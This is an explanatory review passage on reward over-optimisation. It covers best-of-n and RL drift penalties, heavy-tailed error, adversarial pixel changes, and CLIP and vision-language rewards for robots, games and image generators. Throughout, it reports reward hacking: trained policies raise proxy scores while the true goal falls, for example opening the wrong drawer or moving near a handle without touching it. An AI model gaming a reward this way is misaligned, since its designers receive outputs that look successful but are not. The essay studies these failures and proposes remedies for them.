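A designer who tried 10 samples and then 100 would conclude that selecting from more samples is better. If the flaw is unrelated to quality, performance on the goal eventually recovers as samples are added. By then there are about a hundred flawed outputs, and they all get the extra 10 points, so the choice among them depends on the rest of their score. If the flawed outputs are all poor, performance does not recover.

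### The rise and fall in practice

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model (a network that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised against the small ones by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and later fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised system has moved from the original model. For best-of-n, the curve fitted

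gold score = d (a − b d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = a/2b. They chose this formula with data from up to 1,000 samples, and it held up when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation.

Independent, normally distributed error cannot cause a fall in the goal, because under the rule above the expected goal always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on.

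A simpler mechanism can also cause a fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems with right and wrong answers, where right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few samples the averages decide which answer wins, and with many samples the extremes do. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

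n* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

If right answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviation is 1.0 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. Whether 100 samples are safe therefore depends on a difference in spread that would be hard to measure with most validation sets.

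In the same model, whether choosing the higher-scoring of two samples beats taking a single sample depends only on how often a right answer outscores a wrong one. CLIPScore's 99.3% accuracy on pairs of captions measures this kind of frequency, so it is weak evidence about the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the outputs in the higher-scoring curve as correct, and stops sampling near n*. With a flaw like the +10 error, the higher-scoring curve could consist of the flawed outputs, and the rule would then count them as correct.

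### Heavy tails and the drift penalty

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = average score − λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. Designers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the score measures accurately.

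Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no drift, yet achieve no more of the goal than the original model did. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

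Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³, and we want to raise the average score by at least 10 points. We could make the model score above 1,000 on 1% of its outputs. Such scores originally had a probability of one in a billion, but the drift is only 0.15 nats because so few outputs change. Scoring above a million on one output in 100,000 would also raise the average by at least 10 points, with a drift of only 0.0003 nats, so more extreme hacks need less drift. If the scores were normally distributed, scores above 1,000 would be so improbable that the first plan would need a drift of about 5,000 nats.

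In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outputs whose probability has grown enormously. The order-2 version gives the two plans penalties of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme hack now receives the larger penalty. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

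Heavy tails may not be common in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open reward models gave to text written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They then used a gradient-guided search to find high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that using it one per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

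Unlike a probe's score, a cosine cannot exceed 1, so its error cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the remedies. But a bounded error can still be large compared with ordinary variation. If the CLIP rewards of ordinary images had a standard deviation of 0.03, an error of ten standard deviations would be 0.3, well below the limit of 1.

### When the error depends on the goal

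Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the goal without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that over-optimisation in language models comes from dependence between the error and the goal.

Maximising a score can fail even if its error averages zero at every level of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of average have noisy scores, and all others have exact scores. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it works out to 1, the top of the noisy range. With either limit, selecting for ever higher scores eventually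 stops improving the expected goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence between goal and error more systematically. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the score is maximised, even if goal and error are correlated. But the correlation between score and goal among the selected outputs tends to zero as selection tightens. In the first example above, it falls from 0.8 overall to 0.38 among the top 1% of scores. A weak correlation among top outputs is therefore not a sign that optimisation has started to do harm.

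In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, so that outputs with little of the goal tend to have the largest errors. Maximising the score then drives the goal to its minimum, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This complicates the usual summary, given in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), that the outcome gets worse as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

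A drift penalty can help when the error is bounded, but only if the designer sets it well. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, starts from the known solution of the penalised objective:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / λ)

If two images were equally likely under the original model, their relative likelihood under the new model therefore depends only on their scores. In the table's case where one output in a thousand is flawed and poor, lowering λ from 2 to 1 raises the share of flawed outputs the new model produces from 5% to 64%. The average score rises from 1.1 to 6.1, but the average goal falls from +0.4 to −0.9, so choosing λ by score alone would favour the worse setting. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this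 may depend on their training settings.

How much drift is safe depends on how much data the score rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted drift in nats. Drift beyond about log M adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model, and the peak gain followed √log M closely, although log M fitted nearly as well. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. The result gives no drift budget for a CLIP reward, because CLIP learned from captions and not from judgments about the task.

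### Changes too small to see

An optimiser that controls an image's pixels can follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to raise the score. It can therefore reach a flawed output without one having to appear by chance.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why this works so well with a linear score, w · x, where x lists the pixel values and w their weights. If each value may change by at most ε, the best change is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

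ε × m × n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. Every single change stays tiny, but the total grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If w has length one and weights them all equally, each weight is about 0.0026. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255 of the full range. Shifting every value up by one step, which nobody would notice, raises the score by about 1.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.004, so adding random noise to test images is a poor way to predict what a gradient search will find.

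Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. A network trained to read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible in this case, but people could still read the digits. Training the network on such images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training it on randomly altered images left the rate at 86% or more.

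Real encoders follow the linear argument only in part. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a cosine of 0.2 cannot rise by 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together. For such networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every point at which the straight line from an image to its altered version passes from one piece to the next. Under the strict linear explanation, both images would lie on the same piece, but the line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

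They conclude that the linear explanation is false. A milder conclusion seems fairer, since the starting gradient did lead to images that the networks misclassified. The argument explains how invisible changes can add up, but ε × m × n is a poor guide to how far a real score will move. A search can handle the nonlinearity by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The networks were small classifiers, and CLIP may be more or less nonlinear than they were.

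*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes two rival explanations for why altered images fool a network. The images may lie in pockets of very improbable inputs, or the network may use features that predict the right label but that small changes can easily alter. In the second case, the network has learned a real pattern in its training images, but not the concept people have in mind.

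### Three causes and their remedies

The word "error" covers three different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The direction may track a confound. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to score length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. More data of the same kind would not help, because length and quality would still be correlated. The designer must refit the direction using examples that separate the two, such as short good answers and long bad ones. A drift penalty limits the damage but does not correct the direction.

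The direction may also be right but leave out other things the designer cares about. Suppose a captioning model can divide one unit of effort between matching the picture (m) and writing good English (1 − m), and readers value the result at √m + √(1 − m). At m = 0.2 the value is 1.34. Training that rewards only the match raises the value to 1.41 at m = 0.5, then lowers it to 1.00 at m = 1. The score measures the match perfectly throughout, so a more accurate encoder would not help. The designer has to add the missing quantity to the reward, as the grammar score did for CLIP-trained captions, or set a minimum for it, and it is hard to know in advance what will be missing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this problem objective compression, since many different behaviours end up with the same score.

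Finally, the encoder may misread outputs unlike its training data, so a direction that works on ordinary images and texts fails on them. A drift penalty and training the encoder on its own failures help most in this case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the reward estimates pessimistic before best-of-n selects an output. It also notes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share some mistakes. Designers can also collect new labels on the optimised outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total drift into k such rounds adds a gain proportional to log k, if their formula holds in every round.

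To tell these causes apart, a designer can examine bad outputs that score high. If ordinary examples that have the suspected confound but lack the concept also score high, the direction tracks the confound. If the bad output has plenty of the concept but lacks some other quality, the reward omits that quality. If only unusual examples get the wrong score, the encoder is misrepresenting them. One output can have several of these faults. For example, the CLIP-trained captions went wrong both because the reward didn't measure grammar and because the encoder misrepresented unfamiliar text.

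### Which searches find errors most easily

Ranking existing items applies the mildest optimisation pressure to a direction. Choosing the top result from 25,000 photographs is mathematically the same as best-of-25,000 sampling, but people took the photographs for reasons unrelated to the ranking, so strange inputs are scarce. This can change once someone starts making pictures to rank well.

Best-of-n can only select from outputs the model produces. An error that occurs once in a million outputs takes about a million samples to find, and one that occurs once in a trillion is too rare to find in practice.

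Reinforcement learning removes much of this protection because it changes what the model produces. Suppose a flaw starts at one in a million outputs and each update doubles its odds. After 20 updates, it appears in about half the outputs. Training can only reinforce a flaw it has sampled, but a partial version that scores slightly better is enough to start this growth. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. When they plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it can keep optimising.

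Gradient ascent on the input finds errors most easily, since it doesn't rely on sampling them by chance and can adjust every value at once. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues' search found had a probability of roughly e^−1,340 under the original model, so best-of-n would never have produced it. Its reward was only about 2 points above the average, though, so reaching strange inputs does not guarantee finding large errors. The optimiser also has to control the input directly. For example, a robot rewarded for camera images can move its body but cannot set each pixel separately.

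Steering is hard to place in this order because it involves no search. It pushes activations along one fixed line, so it cannot pick out the error that scores highest. Weak steering may be gentler than best-of-n, but a large enough push will take the activations outside the range that text produces, whatever the prompt. Steering then risks the same kind of misreading as gradient ascent, inside the model instead of at its input.

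The order describes how far each method can move from the original model, but even a method that stays close can exploit a flaw near the starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The most common one is worthless and makes up half of the model's outputs, but the score badly overrates it. Taking the better-scoring of two samples therefore lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. In another example, the score overrates two rare outputs, and best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10 as n grows. Wahi also shows that a policy further from the original model can exploit the score less than a nearer policy does, if it moves away from the overrated output.

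## What do agents learn from CLIP rewards?

A CLIP reward can teach an agent a pose that a single image shows clearly. On longer tasks in cartoon-like games, agents given CLIP rewards have done worse than agents given no extra reward.

### Teaching a humanoid to kneel

Rocamonde and colleagues used the plain CLIP reward to train a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses, with one goal sentence for each.

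During training, a network called the policy chooses the robot's movements, and the program renders an image of each new state. After collecting a batch of 3,200 steps, the program embeds the images and computes the reward for each step, which is the cosine between the image's embedding and that of the goal sentence. The program embeds the goal sentence only once. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, uses the stored steps and their rewards to update the policy. This process repeats for 10 million steps, divided into attempts of 100 steps each.

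The robot had a 100% success rate at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. Its success rate was 64% for putting its hands on its hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and for crossing its arms. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot tell such poses apart. Better prompts and more tuning did not help much.

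Success depended on how the simulator looked. With the original graphics, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours for the robot and the background raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, agents learned to drive a car up a mountain only after the researchers gave the car and the mountain realistic textures. The size of the CLIP model mattered even more, since three smaller models produced no successful kneeling while the largest reached 100%.

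For each task, Rocamonde and colleagues trained with four random seeds and kept the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 attempts and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the attempt. Selecting by CLIP reward makes this a fairly tough test, because it favours any policy that has learned to exploit the reward. Relying on a single rater is a weakness, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure might be biased.

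The paper's abstract calls CLIP rewards "remarkably robust" if the model is large enough, but the paper leaves robustness to optimisation pressure for future work. The five successes are evidence that 10 million steps of training did not break the reward for those poses, but they are little evidence about longer training or an agent with more control over the image.

### A distance between rewards

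Human ratings are slow, so Rocamonde and colleagues also compared CLIP models by EPIC distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent. For a task with a clear goal, it reduces to

distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and human labels, with 1 for images that show the goal and 0 for the rest. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation and about 0.71 for none.

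EPIC distance improved smoothly as the CLIP models grew, but success at kneeling jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest. EPIC distance was therefore useful for ranking the models but not for predicting which one would work.

Rocamonde and colleagues write that the quality of the best policy under a CLIP reward depends entirely on ρ. That claim is too strong, because the best policy leads to the highest-scoring states, and a few overrated states hardly affect a correlation. In the earlier example with one flawed output in a thousand, the correlation fell only from 0.80 to 0.78, which would raise the EPIC distance from 0.32 to 0.33, even though every large search selects a flawed output. The labelled images also came from agents trained with the largest model, so they may not include whatever agents trained with the smaller models did instead of kneeling.

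### Removing what the goal doesn't mention

Much of an image's embedding has nothing to do with the goal. Goal-baseline regularisation, also from Rocamonde and colleagues, tries to remove this part with a second sentence that describes the ordinary state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, all of length one. Draw the straight line through b and g, and let p be the point on it closest to s. The reward is

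reward = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine, because |s − g|² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length one. The step from s to p is perpendicular to the line, so Pythagoras' theorem splits the formula into two penalties:

reward = 1 − ½ |p − g|² − ½ (1 − α)² |s − p|²

The first penalty grows with distance from the goal along the line, and the second grows with distance from the line. Raising α shrinks the second penalty, and setting α = 1 (full projection) removes it.

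In this invented example, the third entry of each vector represents scenery. Let b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). A kneeling robot in an odd scene has the embedding K = (0.32, 0.24, 0.917), and a standing robot in a usual scene has the embedding S = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Image | Plain cosine | Distance covered from b to g | Full projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, kneeling | 0.40 | 70% | 0.982 |
| S, standing | 0.48 | 20% | 0.872 |

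The plain cosine gives the standing robot a higher score than the kneeling one because of the scenery, but full projection reverses the order, as does any α above about 0.24.

With full projection, the position along the line depends on the image only through the difference s · g − s · b, which is +0.08 for K and −0.12 for S. The method therefore compares how well the image matches the goal sentence with how well it matches the baseline sentence, and CLIP's training makes such comparisons between sentences reliable.

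The projection ignores the third entry whether it stands for scenery or for something that matters, such as a robot losing its balance. It also weakens any part of the goal that the baseline shares. If the goal is "a red car in the snow" from earlier, with equal weight on red, car and snow, and the baseline is "a car in the snow", the difference between them is mostly redness. A red car on a dry road scores 0.82 by plain cosine and 0.98 after full projection, so the agent has little left to gain from finding snow.

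In practice the benefit was modest. Intermediate values of α improved the EPIC distance for kneeling, mostly in smaller models. All the humanoid success rates given above come from runs with α = 0. For the three poses that had failed, an α of 0.2 made little difference and larger values made the results worse.

### Agents that do worse with the reward

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested CLIP rewards on longer tasks in three environments. Montezuma's Revenge is an old platform game, for which they wrote a walkthrough of 97 instructions. In Minigrid, which uses simple shapes as graphics, an agent must touch several objects in the right order across a set of rooms. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game. Success is rare in all three, so the researchers used CLIP to reward progress on each instruction.

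The researchers used two earlier designs: Pixl2R, which compares the current frame with the current instruction, and ELLM-, which compares the instruction with recent changes in what the agent has done. Both used a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on expert play, and both move the agent on to the next instruction once it has collected 2.0 points for the current one. An agent that earned 0.4 points per step for standing somewhere vaguely related to the instruction would therefore move on after five steps without carrying it out.

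Huang and colleagues first checked whether the scores noticed mistakes. They took recordings with matching instructions and spoiled the match in several ways:

- playing the recording backwards
- negating the instruction
- joining two recordings and their two instructions, then reordering one side
- cutting one half from either side of a joined pair

The spoiled pairs still got high scores. One of these tests is unfair, because a recording of two tasks does fulfil an instruction that asks only for the first. The others show that the model is insensitive to order and negation, as CLIP is in general. Fine-tuning hadn't fixed this, even though the training data included similar spoiled pairs as examples that should score low.

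The agents then received rewards in many places. In Montezuma's Revenge, they were even rewarded for falling off cliffs. The table compares them with agents that had no extra reward and with agents that had a curiosity reward called DEIR, which is given for seeing something new. The scores combine success rates across subtasks.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average against curiosity |
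|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

Agents trained with CLIP rewards did worse than agents with no extra reward in every game, although the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were small. In Minigrid, a curiosity reward worked well on its own but not when combined with the CLIP rewards. The Crafter results are harder to attribute to CLIP. Huang and colleagues found that the fixed instructions themselves hindered the agent there because they did not cover events like a zombie attack.

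Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards that the fine-tuned models gave on held-out test pairs were correct. But the fine-tuning data came from experts, and an agent that is still learning gets into situations that experts avoid.

### Are false rewards worse than missing ones?

Huang and colleagues argue that false positive rewards do more harm than false negatives, where the agent succeeds but gets no reward. The intuition is good, because an agent that misses a reward keeps searching, while a false reward gives it a reason to stay in the wrong place.

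One experiment compared missing rewards with false ones in Montezuma's Revenge, starting from a perfect reward built from the game's internal data. One version removed a given percentage of the correct rewards. The other kept them all but gave an extra 0.1, once, at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more harm, but the two changes may not be equal in size, since a tenth of the map may contain many more locations than a tenth of a walkthrough has steps.

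In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. An earlier theorem limits how much harm this estimate can do if it is never too high, but a single overestimate can break that condition. Losing this guarantee does not prove that learning gets worse. Huang and colleagues also concede that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the effect of false positives.

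Their remedy, BIMI, makes the reward more cautious. It pays only when the cosine passes a threshold, which they set from a collection of correct pairs, and it pays only once per instruction. It also pays less for instructions that seem to succeed all the time:

reward = 1 − (share of recent steps at which this instruction passed the threshold)

If "climb the ladder" passed at 30% of the steps in the previous round of play, it now pays 0.7.

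BIMI made the CLIP reward much less harmful overall. It raised Pixl2R's score by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge and by 199% in Minigrid, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. Pixl2R with BIMI still scored below curiosity alone in all three games. Combining BIMI with curiosity clearly improved on curiosity alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.267 compared with 0.174. The combination scored slightly higher than curiosity in Minigrid (57.7 compared with 55.5) and much lower in Crafter (11.0 compared with 19.7).

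### Why the two papers disagree

A pose is a much shorter task than a walkthrough. One image shows whether the robot is kneeling, regardless of the order of its earlier movements. A walkthrough depends on order, which a single frame can't show, and CLIP is mostly insensitive to order even when given several frames.

The humanoid agent also earns its reward at every step while it holds the pose. Small false rewards elsewhere do little damage as long as kneeling earns the highest reward. In Huang and colleagues' setup, small false rewards add up until the agent moves on to the next instruction, so it can advance without completing the current one. The pose task requires CLIP to score the right state highest, while the walkthrough also requires it to score everything else low.

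The games' appearance and the size of the CLIP models both give reason to expect poor rewards. The games look like cartoons or abstract shapes, and in Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments, unrealistic graphics were enough to cut the success rate for kneeling to 36%. Huang and colleagues used the original CLIP family, whose largest model has the same basic design as one that Rocamonde and colleagues tested. The agent trained on that model's rewards never learned to kneel.

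The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge, because it should have helped CLIP with the unfamiliar graphics, but CLIP could not learn much about a beginner's mistakes from examples of expert play. Neither paper ran the largest CLIP model on a long task, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. My guess is that task length is the hardest of these problems to fix with a bigger encoder.

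### Comparing goals and learning from success

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) turned the cosine into a yes-or-no reward in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They compared the image with the current goal and with a list of other goals, then converted the cosines into probabilities with the same formula that CLIP uses in training. If the current goal's probability passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the attempt ended.

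Agents learned to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android phone. The true reward rose with the CLIP reward but stayed somewhat below it, and larger models gave better results. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", so their claim doesn't cover longer training. The method also needs a list of alternatives to compare with the current goal. If the list leaves out a likely mistake, an agent that makes it can still be rewarded because no alternative matches better than the goal.

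*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied a simulated robot arm and described CLIP-style rewards as "fuzzy" because they capture the rough meaning of a task but miss details. In a window task, the arm moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In a door task, it went to where the gripper would be after opening the door, again without touching the handle. These final positions resemble success in an image, so the reward did not strongly favor completing the task.

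FuRL adds two small networks on top of the frozen encoders and trains them to score images from successful attempts above images from failed ones. This training needs some successes, so a second agent, trained only on the true task reward, takes turns controlling the arm until they appear. FuRL can therefore speed up learning from a reward that detects when the task is done, but it can't replace that reward.

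### Asking a model whether the task succeeded

Robot researchers have since moved towards larger models that judge a video. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods. Many early ones used the similarity between an image and a sentence. Recent ones often use a generative vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. The designer asks it whether the robot succeeded, how far along the task is or which of two attempts is better. In some methods, the answer comes from the model's text. In others, it comes from extra outputs added to the model and trained on recordings of successes and failures.

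*VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to watch 16 frames of an attempt and answer yes or no to whether it had succeeded. The model answered yes too often, so *VLAW* counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This cautious threshold, similar to BIMI's, substantially reduced the false positives.

Such a model can use several frames in order, and it can process an instruction without first compressing it into one vector. This helps most in judging finished attempts. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of the tasks, while a random choice would pick that attempt in less than half. None of the 27 was a plain cosine reward, so the test doesn't directly measure the improvement over CLIP.

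False positives still occur with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) describes how it gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked.

Liang and colleagues found that evaluators were worst at detecting violated instructions and lost progress. General-purpose models often detected when a robot dropped something, but when it put an object in the wrong place, they signaled a setback barely more often than at other moments, because a neat placement looks like progress. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores, while two ended with higher scores than before the fall.

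GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, detected only 36% of the drops in progress when it compared pairs of frames, and 24% when it received the frames in sequence. No evaluator had a way to report that the result was not visible to the camera. Even when no view showed the task, most of the models that compared pairs of frames reported progress.

### Training on the new reward models

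*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot policy trained on these judgments. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the most revealing mistake was opening the upper drawer instead. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened only the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, after training on different rewards. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are two recent reward models, and the simulator supplied the true reward.

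| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three would have looked good to a designer who watched only the success rate. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward.

Before training, Robometer's scores barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures, with the success scoring higher only 54% of the time. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure of any kind 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved nothing, which are easy to recognise.

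The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The earlier formula for training with a drift penalty predicts that gentle optimisation makes any outcome that scores above the overall average more common. If every attempt scored its group's average and the penalty's weight λ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%. The close match depends on the choice of λ, but the formula predicts that both rates rise for a wide range of values. Both outcomes replace attempts that achieved nothing, so wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they don't score higher than successes.

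A cosine reward failed more clearly in the same work. Luo and colleagues used LIV, a pair of image and text encoders for robot control, to score the last image of each attempt at stacking a red cube on a block, with a blue cube nearby. The optimiser was weak and could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that determine how the policy moves. Over four training runs, each with 64 test attempts, red stacks fell from 81 to 16 and blue stacks rose from 72 to 177, while the average cosine rose by less than 0.01.

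Training on the true reward instead produced 226 red stacks, and the cosine fell in every run. In this scene, moving along the direction led away from the goal. Training on LIV did not reliably increase wrong stacks when the second cube was nearly red, or wrong outcomes on the drawer task. But in four of the six drawer runs, the cosine clearly rose without a reliable gain in success.

Luo and colleagues repaired Robometer by changing the images it scores. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also did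 well on the physical robot.

They also propose a check that a designer can run before training. The designer lets the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, labels the wrong-object failures and compares their average reward with that of the attempts these failures could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces, so it could miss one that the agent discovers later.

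## What do image generators learn from CLIP-based scores?

Unlike a robot, an image generator controls every pixel of the picture that CLIP scores, and it can use the score's gradient to adjust those pixels. Image generation is the hardest test of a CLIP-based score because the search can reach pictures that no camera would take.

### The dog that scored as a cat

Some early text-to-image systems joined CLIP to a GAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers (its code) into a picture. They adjusted the code by gradient ascent until the picture's embedding was close to the prompt's. The GAN was supposed to keep the picture realistic while CLIP made it match the words.

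Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) showed in *FuseDream* how maximising a CLIP score can fail. They started from a picture of a dog and maximised its similarity to "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. They also altered the pixels of an ordinary photograph by following the score's gradient, and got an almost identical photograph with a much higher score. The second result is expected, because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. The first result is more surprising, because the search could only choose among pictures that the GAN produces.

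They remedied this by averaging the score over many copies of the picture that were randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or missing a patch. A faint pattern that raises the score of one picture will usually fail on most of the copies, but a cat is still recognisable after these changes. Maximising the average turned the dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so no one could have told from it which run had produced the cat.

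In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) measured the weakness. They scored successful edits of photographs, the unedited originals and images of pure noise against the text describing each edit. Then they changed every pixel value by at most 2/255, lowering the scores of the edits and raising those of the originals and the noise.

| Picture | Ordinary CLIP | After the changes | Retrained CLIP | After the changes |
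|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited original | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

With ordinary CLIP, slightly altered noise scored as high as a successful edit had before alteration. The retrained version came from fine-tuning the image encoder both to resist small pixel changes and to give low scores to images produced by gradient ascent on its own score. The alterations did not change its ranking, although the edits then scored less than 0.01 higher than the originals.

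Ganz and Elad also mixed noise into good pictures. Ordinary CLIP gave noisier versions higher scores up to a mixing weight of 0.45, while the retrained version's score fell as noise increased. (Their text implies that the weight is the share of noise, but their printed formula makes it the share of the picture.) This is probably because noisy pictures, like word-salad captions, were rare among the wrong answers in CLIP's training.

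In the same work, Ganz and Elad generated pictures by editing pixels directly, using a CLIP model trained only to resist small changes. Averaging over altered copies improved the pictures' FID (a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better) from 82.0 to 47.6, but the fully retrained model of the same size reached 26.7 without any copies. Yet the retrained model's pictures had a lower average CLIP similarity to their prompts, 0.317 compared with 0.334, when measured with ordinary CLIP. Ranking the two methods by this similarity would have favoured the less realistic pictures.

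### One picture for ten paintings

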